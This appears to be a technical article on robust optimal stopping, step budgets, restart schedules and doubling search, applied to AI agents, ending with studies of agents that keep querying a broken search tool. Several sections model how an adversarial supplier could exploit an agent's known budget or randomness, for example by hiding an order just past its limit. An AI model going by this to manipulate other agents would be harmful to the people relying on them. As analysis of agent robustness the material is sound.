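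Before the first toss, she plans to wait for both. The tosses differ with probability 4/9 whichever way the coin leans, so waiting is worth \$2.67. But if the first toss is heads, she needs tails next. In her worst case, tails has a chance of one third, so waiting is worth only \$2 and she takes the \$3. If the first toss is tails, waiting is again worth \$2 in the worst case, but stopping pays only \$1, so she waits. She therefore stops after heads and continues after tails. If the coin favours tails, this earns \$2.33 on average, less than the \$2.50 she turned down.

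She changes her mind because her worst case depends on the first toss. After heads she fears a coin that favours heads, and after tails one that favours tails. Before the first toss, she had to assume the same coin for both outcomes.

A player who foresees this takes the \$2.50. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) develops the same idea for stopping problems in general. It considers only plans the agent would carry out, meaning that at every moment before the planned stop, the agent would rather wait for some later point in the plan than stop immediately. It proves that a longest such plan always exists. In the coin game, that plan is to stop at once.

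### A guaranteed share of the optimum

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2021), in *Robust sequential search*, look for a rule that performs reasonably well after every history, even if it is never exactly optimal. Suppose the purchasing agent has a quote worth 10 and receives one new quote a day, drawn independently from a single distribution that the agent doesn't know. It can return to any earlier quote, and each day of delay reduces the payoff by 10% (a discount factor $\delta$ of 0.9).

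For a distribution $F$ and a history $h$, let $U(F,h)$ be the rule's expected payoff from then on, and let $V(F,h)$ be the highest expected payoff available to an agent that knows $F$. The rule's guarantee is the lowest value of

$$\frac{U(F,h)}{V(F,h)}$$

over all distributions and all histories they could produce. The dynamically robust rule is the one with the highest guarantee. Sunk costs play no role, because both payoffs count only what happens after $h$. The benchmark is also more lenient than the all-knowing searcher used for regret, since it knows the odds but not the quotes to come.

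The guarantee also holds for an agent with any prior over the distributions, because the rule's ratio under a prior is at least its lowest ratio among the distributions the prior includes.

### Deriving the stopping probability

In the simplest case, a new quote is worth either nothing or some higher amount $z$. The agent doesn't know $z$, but once it sees a quote above 10, it knows that nothing better exists and accepts it. Until then, it stops each day with probability $q$.

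One danger is that no better quote ever arrives, in which case the agent should have stopped at once. Let $\kappa$ be the fraction of the 10 that it gets on average. It gets the full amount if it stops today, and otherwise faces the same situation tomorrow at a discount, so $\kappa = q + \delta(1-q)\kappa$, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{q}{1-\delta(1-q)}.$$

The opposite danger is a rare but enormous quote that is worth waiting for. If it arrives each day with probability $\sigma$, an agent that waits for it gets $\delta\sigma z/(1-\delta(1-\sigma))$ on average. An agent that may stop early gets $(1-q)\delta\sigma z/(1-(1-q)\delta(1-\sigma))$, ignoring the comparatively tiny 10. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the ratio of the second amount to the first approaches

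$$\frac{(1-q)(1-\delta)}{1-\delta(1-q)} = 1-\kappa.$$

The guarantee is the smaller of $\kappa$ and $1-\kappa$, so the best choice is $\kappa = 1/2$, which requires

$$q = \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, the agent stops with probability 1/11 each day. If nothing better ever comes, it gets 5 on average instead of 10. If a quote of 10,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving each day, it gets about 50, while an agent that knows the odds gets 89. A more patient agent waits longer, but the guarantee is one half for any discount factor.

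The guarantee improves if the agent knows the highest value a quote could have. If $x$ is the outside option divided by that value, the guarantee rises to

$$\frac12+\frac18\left(x+\sqrt{x(x+8)}\right),$$

as long as the agent is patient enough, which it is in every row of the table.

| Outside option as a share of the highest possible value | Guaranteed share of the optimum | Daily chance of stopping if $\delta = 0.9$ |
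|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 9% |
| 1/10 | 62.5% | 14% |
| 1/6 | 66.7% | 17% |
| 1/3 | 75% | 23% |
| 1/2 | 82% | 31% |

### Why the rule randomises and ignores the past

Without randomising, the agent can't guarantee more than it would get by never searching. If it plans to stop after a certain number of worthless quotes, the next quote could be the highest possible one. If it plans never to stop, it may search forever and get nothing. With an outside option of 10 and a maximum of 60, a deterministic rule guarantees at most $10/(0.9 \times 60)$, or 19%, compared with 67% for the robust rule. A fixed step budget is deterministic, and so is nearly every rule that is optimal for a particular set of odds.

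The robust rule also ignores every past quote except the best one. If 99% of quotes were worth 60, a hundred worthless quotes in a row would be very unlikely, but not impossible. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution that could have produced the history, so the agent never rules out any distribution that matters to its decision. An opponent therefore can't discourage the agent with a run of bad results, but the agent also can't learn from an honest run of them. In the archive, an agent that knew the odds gave up after four failures, whereas this one would be no closer to giving up after a thousand.

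The worst distributions have only two values because the agent makes only two kinds of mistake: stopping when a better quote is coming, and continuing when none is. Continuing does the most harm when the distribution never produces a better quote. Stopping usually does the most harm when quotes are either worthless or the highest possible, because a quote of intermediate value would give the agent something to fall back on.

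### More than two values

If quotes can have many values, the agent no longer knows whether a better quote is the best it will see. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk show that it can still guarantee a quarter of the optimum by stopping with the same probability, $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$, whatever its best quote so far.

The worst case is again a rare, enormous quote. The agent loses half of the value, on average, because it may stop before the quote arrives. It then loses half of what remains because it doesn't recognise the quote as the best and delays accepting it. The guarantee is $\kappa(1-\kappa)$, which is at most 1/4. If there is no upper limit on the value of a quote, no rule that depends only on the best quote so far can guarantee more. It is an open question whether a more complicated rule could.

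A limit on the possible values helps a great deal. The guarantees in the table still hold as long as the outside option is at least about 1/89 of the highest possible value. When it is at least a sixth of that value, the agent can use a simple rule from an earlier version of Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's paper and treat the best quote so far as the new outside option. With a maximum of 60, the agent stops with probability 17% when its best quote is worth 10, 23% at 20, and 31% at 30.

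For smaller outside options, the optimal rule is still based on the guarantee set at the start. After a better quote arrives, the agent might want to switch to a rule with a higher guarantee, which the published results don't account for. The original guarantee still holds if the agent keeps to the original rule. The results also cover only searches in which waiting reduces the agent's payoff by a percentage. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk leave open how to search when each step has a fixed fee, as in the archive.

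### Stopping under a set of priors

An agent often knows the odds only roughly. It can then use a set of priors and choose the plan with the best worst case within that set. The coin game showed that such an agent may not keep to its plan.

*Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors* (Riedel, 2009) presents a theory of when this problem disappears. The main condition, set out in the 2007 paper, is that if one prior in the set describes events up to some point and another describes them afterwards, the set of priors must also contain their combination. The coin game violates this condition because its set contains a coin that favours heads and one that favours tails, but none that favours tails on the first toss and heads on the second.

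If the condition holds, along with some technical ones, the agent can work backwards from the last step as it would with known odds. Let $X_t$ be the payoff from stopping at step $t$. The value of the search at that step is

$$U_t = \max\left\{X_t,\ \min_P E_P[U_{t+1}]\right\},$$

where the minimum covers every prior $P$ in the set. The agent stops the first time $U_t$ equals $X_t$, and it never wants to revise this plan.

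To satisfy the condition in the coin game, the player could assume that the chance of heads may be anything between one third and two thirds, and may change after each toss. Waiting for both tosses is then worth \$2 from the start, and the best plan that involves any waiting is worth \$2.33. She takes the \$2.50 and has no reason to regret it. This assumption keeps her choices consistent, but it makes her guard against a coin that changes between tosses, even if she knows that nobody can change it.

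Riedel also shows that the agent behaves as if it held one particular prior. For example, a driver wants to park close to a destination but doesn't know what share of the spaces are free. The driver should act as if the lowest plausible share were correct. If that share is one in a hundred, the driver should start looking 68 spaces away and take the first free space. If one space in ten is actually free, the driver parks about 59 spaces away on average, whereas someone who knew the true share would have started looking six spaces away. An opponent could therefore make the agent settle too early just by making very poor odds seem possible.

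### Wald's problem with uncertain starting odds

An agent that knows the prior odds of two hypotheses can use Wald's sequential test to decide when it has enough evidence to choose between them. In *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2024) study an agent that has only a range of priors. After each result, the agent updates every prior in the range and considers the worst case again. The paper doesn't impose Riedel's condition, so the agent's preferences can change as results come in.

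Their model runs in continuous time, but a version with separate steps shows the same pattern. Suppose the purchasing agent must decide whether to sign a contract that may contain a harmful clause. The right decision is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. Each reading costs 5 and finds the clause half the time if it is there. An agent that knew the odds would keep reading as long as the chance of a clause was above 10%. It would sign after two fruitless readings if the chance started at 20%, and after six if it started at 80%. The purchasing agent knows only that the chance is between 20% and 80%.

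At the start, the agent worries most about wasting money looking for a clause that isn't there. Its best plan is to stop after three fruitless readings with probability 41%, and after four otherwise. But after four fruitless readings, the highest chance in its range that the clause exists is still 20%, and the agent now worries most about signing a contract with a clause it missed. It therefore keeps reading until the sixth failure.

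An agent that foresees this sometimes signs after two or fewer readings, because it can't trust itself to stop after three or four.

| Agent | Fruitless readings before it signs | Worst-case average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Can commit to a plan | 3 or 4 | 82.1 |
| Doesn't foresee its later choices | 6 | 73.7 |
| Foresees its later choices | At most 2 in 21% of cases, otherwise 6 | 75.6 |

Auster and colleagues prove that with a wider range of starting odds, the earliest possible stop comes sooner and the latest comes later. An agent with no information about the odds stops at a constant rate. In the contract example, it would have a 14% chance of signing before each reading and would average about 68 whether or not there was a clause. As a clause becomes less likely, this agent reads for longer on average, whereas an agent that knew the odds would eventually read less.

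An opponent could exploit both tendencies just by making the agent less certain of the starting odds. An opponent who had hidden a clause would benefit when the agent signed hastily, and one paid per page would benefit when it searched for a long time.

The conflict arises because signing is good in one state and bad in the other. When the agent gives up on the archive, it gets the same payoff whether or not the figure was there, so a maxmin agent uses the lowest chance in its range throughout.

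Making the set of priors consistent stops the agent from changing its mind, but the agent still searches longer. In a related problem, *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) finds that an agent with consistent priors also gathers more evidence as its uncertainty about the odds grows. Beyond a certain level, it gathers none.

### When the opponent can react

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's guarantees assume that quotes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A supplier can choose the distribution only before the search begins, so it is an oblivious opponent with limited powers.

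Watching the agent helps the supplier surprisingly little in this problem. Until the search ends, the supplier sees only that the agent has continued, and it could have planned for that in advance. Being able to choose when its quotes arrive matters more. Suppose the agent has an outside option of 10, quotes are worth at most 60, and the only good quote, worth 60, arrives after nine days. An agent that knew the date would wait and get about 23 after discounting. The robust agent, which stops with probability 17% each day, would average 10.7, or 46% of that. The two-thirds guarantee therefore depends on independent draws.

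Some rules work for any sequence of quotes, but they guarantee less. *A Comparison of Performance Measures via Online Search* (2011) describes one for a search without recall or waiting costs, where every quote is worth between $m$ and $M$. The agent accepts the first quote worth at least $\sqrt{Mm}$. With values from 10 to 60, this threshold is about 24.5. If the agent accepts a quote at the threshold, it may miss one worth 60, and if no quote reaches the threshold, it may end up with 10 after passing up nearly 24.5. In either of these worst cases, it gets about 41% of the best quote. No deterministic rule has a better guarantee, and this one covers every sequence, so an adaptive opponent can't weaken it. But if $M$ is 10,000 times $m$, the guarantee is only 1%. With independent draws, discounting and recall, the agent could guarantee a quarter however wide the range.

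#### What randomising protects against

If a supplier can foresee the agent's random draws and knows the agent will stop on day five, it can schedule the quote of 60 for day six. Measured from day five, the agent gets 10 but could have had 54 by waiting, which is the same 19% it could guarantee without searching. *Oracle-Augmented Prophet Inequalities* (2024) calls this kind of opponent an "almighty adversary". Such an opponent knows the agent's random decisions and the values on offer before it chooses their order.

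Auster and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent has no reason to toss a coin if it believes that Nature can choose the odds after seeing the result. The agent may still stop early to keep itself from searching too long later.

The harness can reduce the risk of an opponent learning when the agent will stop by deciding at random, at each step, whether to stop. If it picks the stopping step in advance, a single leak reveals that step. With a new draw at each step, a leak of past results reveals only that the agent hasn't stopped yet, as long as the opponent can't predict the next draw.

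An adaptive supplier that can't foresee the draws can still limit the agent to 19% of what the best choice in hindsight would get. It sends worthless quotes until the agent stops, then sends one worth 60 the next day. Such a supplier is an adaptive offline opponent. *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries* (Boyar, Ellen and Larsen, 2020) restates the classic result that if a randomised algorithm achieves a competitive ratio against such an opponent, some deterministic algorithm achieves it too.

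Randomising also has limited value against an adaptive online opponent, which must make its own choices as it goes. Ben-David and colleagues proved that if one algorithm has a ratio of $c$ against this opponent and another has a ratio of $d$ against an oblivious one, then some deterministic algorithm has a ratio of $cd$. *Online Payment Network Design* (2019) uses this to show that in one network problem, where no deterministic algorithm has a finite ratio, no randomised algorithm has a finite ratio against an adaptive opponent either.

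For the purchasing agent, however, the comparison in hindsight exaggerates the loss. The supplier sent the quote of 60 only because the agent had stopped. If the agent had waited, it would have received more worthless quotes. The best it could have done against this supplier was to take the 10 immediately, and the robust rule gets two thirds of that on average. When the opponent reacts, the benchmark should be what the agent could have got by acting differently, given how the opponent would have responded.

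#### Searches in which the agent chooses where to look

An adaptive opponent gains more when the agent's choices reveal information. Auster and Che's rule for two \$2 folders keeps the worst-case regret to \$2.91, partly by randomising which folder the agent reads first. If the supplier can see that choice and move the lead time to the other folder, the rule's worst-case regret rises to \$3.64. An agent that allows for this can reduce it to \$3.20 by starting 80% of the time instead of 73%. Hiding the random draw doesn't help once the agent has opened a folder.

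Riedel's condition already covers some adaptive opponents. If the set of priors allows the odds to change after every result, it also allows an opponent to change them within the agent's bounds. The resulting rule doesn't depend on hidden random draws. The bounds are the rule's weak point, because an opponent that can set the chance of success to zero defeats any rule that assumes the chance is at least one in a hundred.

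The results on Wald's problem offer no such protection, because they assume that each reading has the same chance of finding a clause that is in the contract. A supplier that controls the portal can leave the clause out every time the agent opens the contract, and the agent will sign after at most six readings that find nothing.

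## What a fixed or growing step budget guarantees

In the search for quotes, a deterministic rule could guarantee only 19% of the optimum, because the agent might stop just before a much better quote arrived. Stopping early does less harm when a human can always supply what the agent is looking for, because the agent then loses at most the effort of asking. In that case, a step budget is a good worst-case rule, as long as the steps it allows take about as much effort as asking.

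### A limit set by the price of escalating

Suppose each search step uses 1 unit of resources and the search would succeed on step $D$. The agent doesn't know $D$, which is infinite if the search would never succeed. The agent can escalate at any time, which uses $B$ units and always works. This is the ski-rental problem, in which skis cost 1 a day to rent and $B$ to buy. An agent that knew $D$ would search if $D$ were below $B$ and otherwise escalate at once, so the minimum possible use is $\min(D,B)$ units.

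Now let the agent escalate once $B-1$ steps have failed. If $D$ is below $B$, it pays $D$, the same as with hindsight. Otherwise it pays $B-1$ for the failed steps and $B$ for escalating, where $B$ alone would have been enough. Its cost is therefore at most

$$\frac{2B-1}{B} = 2-\frac1B$$

times the best choice in hindsight. For $B = 20$, that is 39 against 20.

No other fixed limit does better. Until the agent succeeds, it sees only failures, so every deterministic rule amounts to escalating after some number $k$ of failed steps. An opponent who knows $k$ can set $D = k+1$, so that the first step the agent skips is the one that would have succeeded. MIT's *Competitive Analysis* (2006), a set of course notes, works out the ratio in this worst case:

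$$\frac{k+B}{\min(k+1,B)} = \begin{cases} 1+\dfrac{B-1}{k+1} & \text{if } k < B,\\[2mm] 1+\dfrac{k}{B} & \text{if } k \ge B.\end{cases}$$

The first expression falls as $k$ rises and reaches $2-1/B$ at $k = B-1$. The second starts at 2 and rises. For $B = 20$:

| Failed steps before escalating | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 1.95 |
| 40 | 3 |
| 100 | 6 |

A step budget therefore guarantees little unless someone sets it according to the cost of escalating. If a harness gives every task 100 steps before escalating, the ratio is 6 when escalating costs as much as 20 steps, 51 when it costs as much as 2, and about 11 when it costs as much as 1,000.

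Every limit from 0 to 19 failed steps has the same largest regret, 19, so an agent choosing a fixed limit by regret has no reason to prefer any of them. But the longest of these limits has the best competitive ratio, because a regret of 19 is smaller relative to 20 than to 1.

The proof assumes that escalating works. If the human has no answer and the agent goes back to searching, the total is $D + B$. The search needed at least $B$ steps in that case, so the total is still at most twice the best possible in hindsight. But if the search can't succeed either, the total has no limit unless the agent is allowed to give up. A wrong answer, like many the larger model gave in Shaikh's test, is worse than no answer because the agent accepts it and stops.

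The same arithmetic applies to a budget that ends in giving up, but the guarantee is then much less reassuring. In the archive example, the figure was worth \$100 and each pass cost \$5, so losing the figure was equivalent to paying for 20 passes. An agent that gives up after 19 failed passes has spent \$95 and forgone \$100, for a total of \$195. That is only 1.95 times the \$100 it would have lost by giving up immediately, but the agent is still \$95 poorer than if it had never searched.

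### Choosing the limit at random

An oblivious opponent can't place the success just beyond a limit that the agent draws at random. Even one coin toss helps, as in MIT's example, where a biased coin decides between the usual limit and one about half as long. For $B = 20$, the agent would escalate after 9 failures with probability 40% and after 19 otherwise, which lowers the ratio from 1.95 to about 1.75.

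The best rule picks a limit at random from 0 to $B-1$, with each limit more likely than the one before it by a factor of $B/(B-1)$. For $B = 20$, the agent escalates immediately 2.9% of the time and waits for all 19 failures 7.8% of the time. Its average cost is 1.56 times that of the best choice in hindsight, whatever $D$ is. *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems*, by Karlin, Manasse and colleagues, studies the same choice for processors waiting for a shared resource and shows that the best ratio approaches $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58, as $B$ grows.

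To see why no rule can do better, suppose that each of the first $B$ steps succeeds with probability $1/B$, and that the search never succeeds if all of them fail. Another step costs 1 and has a $1/B$ chance of saving $B$, so the agent exactly breaks even on it. Every limit up to $B$ therefore costs $B$ on average, and longer ones cost more. An agent with hindsight would pay

$$B\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac1B\right)^B\right]$$

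on average, or 12.8 for $B = 20$. Dividing 20 by 12.8 gives 1.56. If a rule had a lower ratio for every $D$, it would also have a lower one on average here, which is impossible.

The randomised guarantee is an average, and single runs can be much worse. Dinitz, Im and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental*, point out that if the search would have succeeded at step $B/2$, the agent's cost is more than twice the hindsight cost in over 37% of runs, which never happens with the fixed limit. A compromise is to require that the agent's cost never exceed three times the hindsight cost. The agent must then search for at least about $B/2$ steps before escalating, and by their formula its average ratio rises only to 1.68 when $B$ is large.

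Against an adaptive opponent, randomising gains nothing in this problem. Karlin and colleagues report that no rule can then guarantee a ratio below 2.

### What the limit costs when the odds are known

The purchasing agent's search for a lead time shows how much the worst-case limit differs from a rule based on known odds. In the example from Wang and colleagues, a period of delay costs 1 and a search costs 0.1, so each failed step costs 1.1. Escalating costs the interruption fee $\kappa$, plus 1 for the answer and 2 for the average wait, which is equivalent to $(\kappa+3)/1.1$ failed steps.

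| Interruption fee $\kappa$ | Price of asking, in steps | Failures before asking, worst-case limit | Failures before asking, known odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 60 | 57.3 | 56 | 6 |

A small part of the gap arises because Wang and colleagues' agent can keep searching after it asks. If asking ended the search, as it does in ski rental, an agent that knew the odds would ask after 1, 2, 3 and 6 failures. The rest arises because the agent learns from each failure, which halves the odds that the figure is in the records. Doubling the penalty for asking therefore justifies only about one more search. The worst-case limit does not take this evidence into account and grows in proportion to the penalty.

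If asking carries a fee of 60 and ends the search, an agent that knows the odds and asks after six failures pays 29.7 on average. Under the worst-case limit, it pays 51.2 on average. Most of the difference comes from the 40% of cases in which the figure is missing and the agent makes 56 useless passes before asking.

This extra cost protects the agent against wrong odds. If a supplier arranged for the figure to turn up on the seventh pass, the agent that asks after six failures would spend 69.6 to get a figure it could have had for 7.7, about nine times as much. An agent that someone had convinced that the figure was certainly there would never ask. The limit makes the agent ask after 56 failures whatever it believes, and keeps its cost below twice the hindsight cost.

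An agent can also use the odds without relying on them completely. Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, let it calculate the best step at which to escalate from predicted odds, then move that step into the range from $\lambda B$ to $B/\lambda$ if it lies outside. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent distrusts the prediction. The ratio is at most $1 + 1/\lambda - 1/B$ even if the prediction comes from someone who wants to mislead the agent. Applied to the fee of 60, the method gives these results:

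| Rule | Failures before asking | Average cost if the odds are right | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known odds only | 6 | 29.7 | 9.0 |
| Range with $\lambda = 1/4$ | 14 | 32.7 | 4.8 |
| Range with $\lambda = 1/2$ | 28 | 38.8 | 2.9 |
| Worst-case limit | 56 | 51.2 | 2.0 |

The first few extra searches improve the worst case the most for the effort they add. Waiting for 14 failures instead of 6 raises the average effort by 10% and cuts the worst-case ratio almost in half.

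### Restarting an approach that has stalled

Sometimes an agent does best to abandon a run and start the same approach again, which can save a lot of time when the length of a run depends on luck. Suppose a run finishes in 10 steps with probability 0.2 and otherwise takes 1,000. An agent that lets the first run finish needs 802 steps on average. If it restarts after every 10 steps, it needs five runs on average, or 50 steps.

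In general, with a run time of $T$ and a cutoff of $t$, the expected total is

$$\frac{E[\min(T,t)]}{P(T\le t)},$$

the average length of a run multiplied by the average number of runs. An agent that knows the odds picks the $t$ that minimises this, and it should keep the same cutoff throughout, because every restart puts it back in the position it started from.

If it doesn't know the odds, it can use a sequence of cutoffs that Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published in 1993:

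$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$$

Each time the agent has made two runs of the same length, it makes one of twice that length. It therefore spends about the same total time on runs of each length, including the power of two closest to the best cutoff. The number of lengths it must try grows with the logarithm of the time needed. If $\ell$ is the lowest expected time for an agent that knows the odds, the expected time for this sequence is at most a constant multiple of $\ell\log\ell$. In the example it takes about 325 steps on average, much more than 50 but much less than 802.

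*Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) notes that this logarithmic loss can make restarting slower than letting one run finish. For example, if a run always takes 16 steps, the sequence spends 64 steps on shorter runs before the first one long enough to finish. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025) describes a simpler alternative, which draws each cutoff $t$ at random with probability proportional to $1/t^2$. About 61% of runs last a single step, and an opponent who knows the rule still can't predict when a long run will come.

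All these guarantees assume that each restart has an independent chance of success, which is often false for AI agents. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) compiles results for coding agents that start again from scratch after a failure. USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 86.7% within five. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, compared with the 79.0% expected under independence.

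USEagent's results fit an agent that can solve half of the tasks, with a two-in-three chance on each attempt, and can never solve the others. Other explanations may also fit. If this one is right, the agent faces the archive problem again, with $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.67$. Its chance of success falls after each failure, from 33% on the first attempt to 17% on the second, 7% on the third and 2% on the fourth. After two or three failures, another restart is rarely worth much, whatever the choice of cutoffs.

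A failed attempt may also make the next one less likely to succeed if the agent can still read it. Yang reports that the coding agent Verdent went from 76.1% to 81.2% over three attempts, and attributes the small gain to mistakes left in the agent's context. The evidence for this cause is weak, because Yang's model has a free parameter that can fit that one number, and attempts by agents that started afresh were also far from independent.

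*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) tested the question more directly by comparing agents that resumed after a failure with agents that restarted. The model gpt-oss completed 29 of 48 goals correctly when it resumed and 43 when it restarted. The small model Qwen3 4B completed 24 of 40 when it resumed and all 40 when it restarted. On the study's main model, restarting after an early failure used 22% less energy per successful goal, even though the agent repeated work. With Mistral, however, resuming after an early tool failure used less energy per successful goal.

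The better choice also varies among stronger models. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), a study of mathematical problems, always restarting beat always continuing for Muse Spark 1.2 and GPT-5.5 but lost to it for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The success of a restart also depends on what the agent keeps from the failed run. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) found that giving a new coding run a written summary of the failed one tended to make the new run repeat the same faulty reasoning. Keeping the code edits but none of the conversation worked better than starting from nothing.

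### Doubling budgets across several approaches

If restarting keeps producing the same failure, the agent needs a different approach. Suppose it has two, only one of which will ever work, and it doesn't know which one or how many steps that approach needs. If it commits to one, it may search forever. It can instead alternate between them with step budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

The classic version of this problem is a search on a line. A robot stands at a long wall with a door somewhere to its left or right. It walks 1 unit one way and returns, walks 2 units the other way and returns, and keeps doubling. As *Online Searching with Turn Cost* explains, the worst place for the door is just beyond a point where the robot turned back. If that point is $2^k$ units away, the robot must first walk $2^{k+1}$ units the other way and return. It then reaches the door on its next walk, so its total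 distance is close to

$$2\left(1+2+\dots+2^{k+1}\right)+2^k \approx 9\cdot 2^k.$$

The ratio is therefore 9, and Beck and Newman proved that no deterministic plan can achieve a lower one. If each walk is $m$ times as long as the last, the ratio is $1+2m^2/(m-1)$, which is lowest at $m = 2$ and rises to 10 at $m = 1.5$ and $m = 3$.

An agent needs this many steps only if leaving an approach takes as many steps as the work it has done, for instance because it has to undo every change. If it can drop the work and start from scratch next time, it spends each failed budget once instead of twice, and the same calculation gives a ratio of 5. If it can pause an approach and resume it later, it can alternate single steps between approaches and take at most twice as many steps as the best choice in hindsight.

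Kao, Ma and colleagues, in *Optimal Constructions of Hybrid Algorithms*, treat the general problem of switching among $w$ approaches. When the agent has to retrace its steps, the best ratio is

$$1+\frac{2w^w}{(w-1)^{w-1}}.$$

The agent tries the $w$ approaches in a fixed cycle, and each budget is $w/(w-1)$ times the last. With three approaches, the budget grows by half each time.

| Number of approaches | Agent can resume | Agent restarts from scratch | Agent has to retrace its steps |
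|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.8 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 10.5 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 13.2 | 25.4 |

Saving the state of an unfinished approach therefore helps more than any refinement of the budgets. Randomising also helps against an oblivious opponent. In a search along a line, choosing the first direction by coin toss lowers the ratio from 9 to 7, and randomising the distances as well lowers it to 4.59. *On the Cyclic Assumption of the Cow-Path Search Algorithm* (Ma and Yin, 2026) fills a gap in the proof that the best randomised plan for any number of paths visits them in a fixed cycle. Ma and Yin rebuilt the argument from their handwritten 1990s notes with help from Claude Opus 5.

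*Revisiting the Problem of Searching on a Line* (2013) points out that the factor of 9 also depends on the agent knowing no upper limit on the distance. Even rough limits can lower the factor a great deal. If the approach that works needs between 10 and 12 steps, the agent should give one approach 12 steps and then try the other. In the worst case it takes 22 steps where 10 would have been enough, a ratio of 2.2.

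An agent that keeps doubling its step budget never stops if neither approach works. It can avoid this by adding a limit based on $B$, the number of steps that escalating counts as. Suppose it restarts from scratch at each switch and escalates once its searches have used about $5B$ steps in total. If it succeeds before then, it has used at most five times the best total in hindsight. If not, any working approach needs more than $B$ steps, so the best choice was to escalate immediately, for a total of $B$, while the agent's total is about $6B$. Adding a second approach therefore weakens the agent's guarantee from 2 to 6 times the best total, and the agent should search about five times as long before it escalates.

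### An opponent who knows the limit

An opponent can make the agent use up its step budget by making every step fail, even without knowing how large the budget is. With $B = 20$, the agent then takes 39 steps on every task instead of 20. This is within the guarantee, but over a hundred purchases it wastes 1,900 steps, and a supplier paid by page view would earn money from all of them. The randomised limit reduces the average waste from 19 steps per task to 11.

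The agent can also learn from one task to the next. Karlin and colleagues describe a rule based only on the previous search. If that search would have needed more than $B$ steps, the agent escalates after a single failure next time. Otherwise, it uses the full limit. Against a supplier that hides everything, the agent's cost per task is soon 21 instead of 39. A supplier that knows the rule can alternate between hiding a figure completely and letting it turn up on the second step, but the agent's total cost is at most about three times the hindsight cost, even against an adaptive opponent.

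Knowing the limit helps an opponent most when the agent has no good option when its budget runs out. If the agent gives up after 50 pages, a supplier can put the genuine order on page 51 without deleting or forging anything. An auditor who read the whole archive would find the order.

The same weakness is more severe with a fixed restart cutoff. In the earlier example, the agent restarted every run after 10 steps. If an opponent adds one step to each run, such as an extra login page, every run that would have succeeded now needs 11 steps, and the agent restarts forever. Luby et al.'s sequence is barely affected because its 16-step runs are still long enough.

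An opponent can also change the limit by changing how many steps asking counts for. With an interruption fee of 8 and a manager who is available half the time, asking counts as 10 steps, so the agent asks after 9 failures. If a supplier keeps the manager busy enough to be available only one period in ten, the average wait rises from 2 periods to 10 and the limit rises to 16 failures. The supplier gets seven more searches out of the agent, all of which the worst-case rule requires.

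## Step budgets and evidence-driven stopping in AI agents

An AI agent typically works under a step budget that its harness enforces. In *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent that repairs software gets 160 turns and one that answers research questions gets 3,500 tokens. A run that goes over its budget counts as a failure. Within the budget, the model usually decides when to stop by choosing a "finish" action instead of another tool. Some harnesses add an outside check that can overrule the model, such as the hidden completion tests in Chen and colleagues' system.

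If models stopped at the right time by themselves, the budget would hardly matter. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured whether they do.

### A search tool that stops working

The most direct test comes from *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, which also describes the run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 kept using a broken search tool. The researchers gave agents 300 questions that each required two facts. Each question had its own library of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts. The agent could take at most eight actions, including its final answer.

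The researchers made the search tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions' libraries. They ran each question under six schedules. The tool worked throughout in one and failed throughout in another. In three more, it failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered. In the last, it started failing at the third result. An agent does poorly on some of these schedules if it quits at the first bad result, and on others if it never quits.

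After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether it was useful or useless. The reply never entered the agent's history, so asking could not change the run. When the tool failed throughout, the agents called 97% to 100% of its results useless. Five of the seven agents almost never acted on these judgments.

| Agent | Questions with five useless results in a row | Questions on which it then answered |
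|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |

Otherwise the models searched until the budget ran out, which was usually a mistake. When the harness forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of the 284 questions. The three smallest models were right 15% to 17% of the time if they answered at that point, and at most 7% of the time if they kept searching.

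The agents' beliefs don't explain this either. Further copies of the agents estimated the chance of success from continuing and from answering immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering at 595 points in its runs, but it answered at only 32 of them.

### Separating the evidence from the clock

An agent that answers late in a failed search may be reacting to the failures or just to the number of steps. When a tool fails from the start, both grow together. The study therefore compares different histories at the same step. In one group, the agent has judged every result so far useless. In the other, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the shares of the two groups that answer after $t$ results. The measure is

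$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_{t=3}^{6} w_t\,(a_t-b_t)}{\sum_{t=3}^{6} w_t}, \qquad w_t=\frac{m_t n_t}{m_t+n_t},$$

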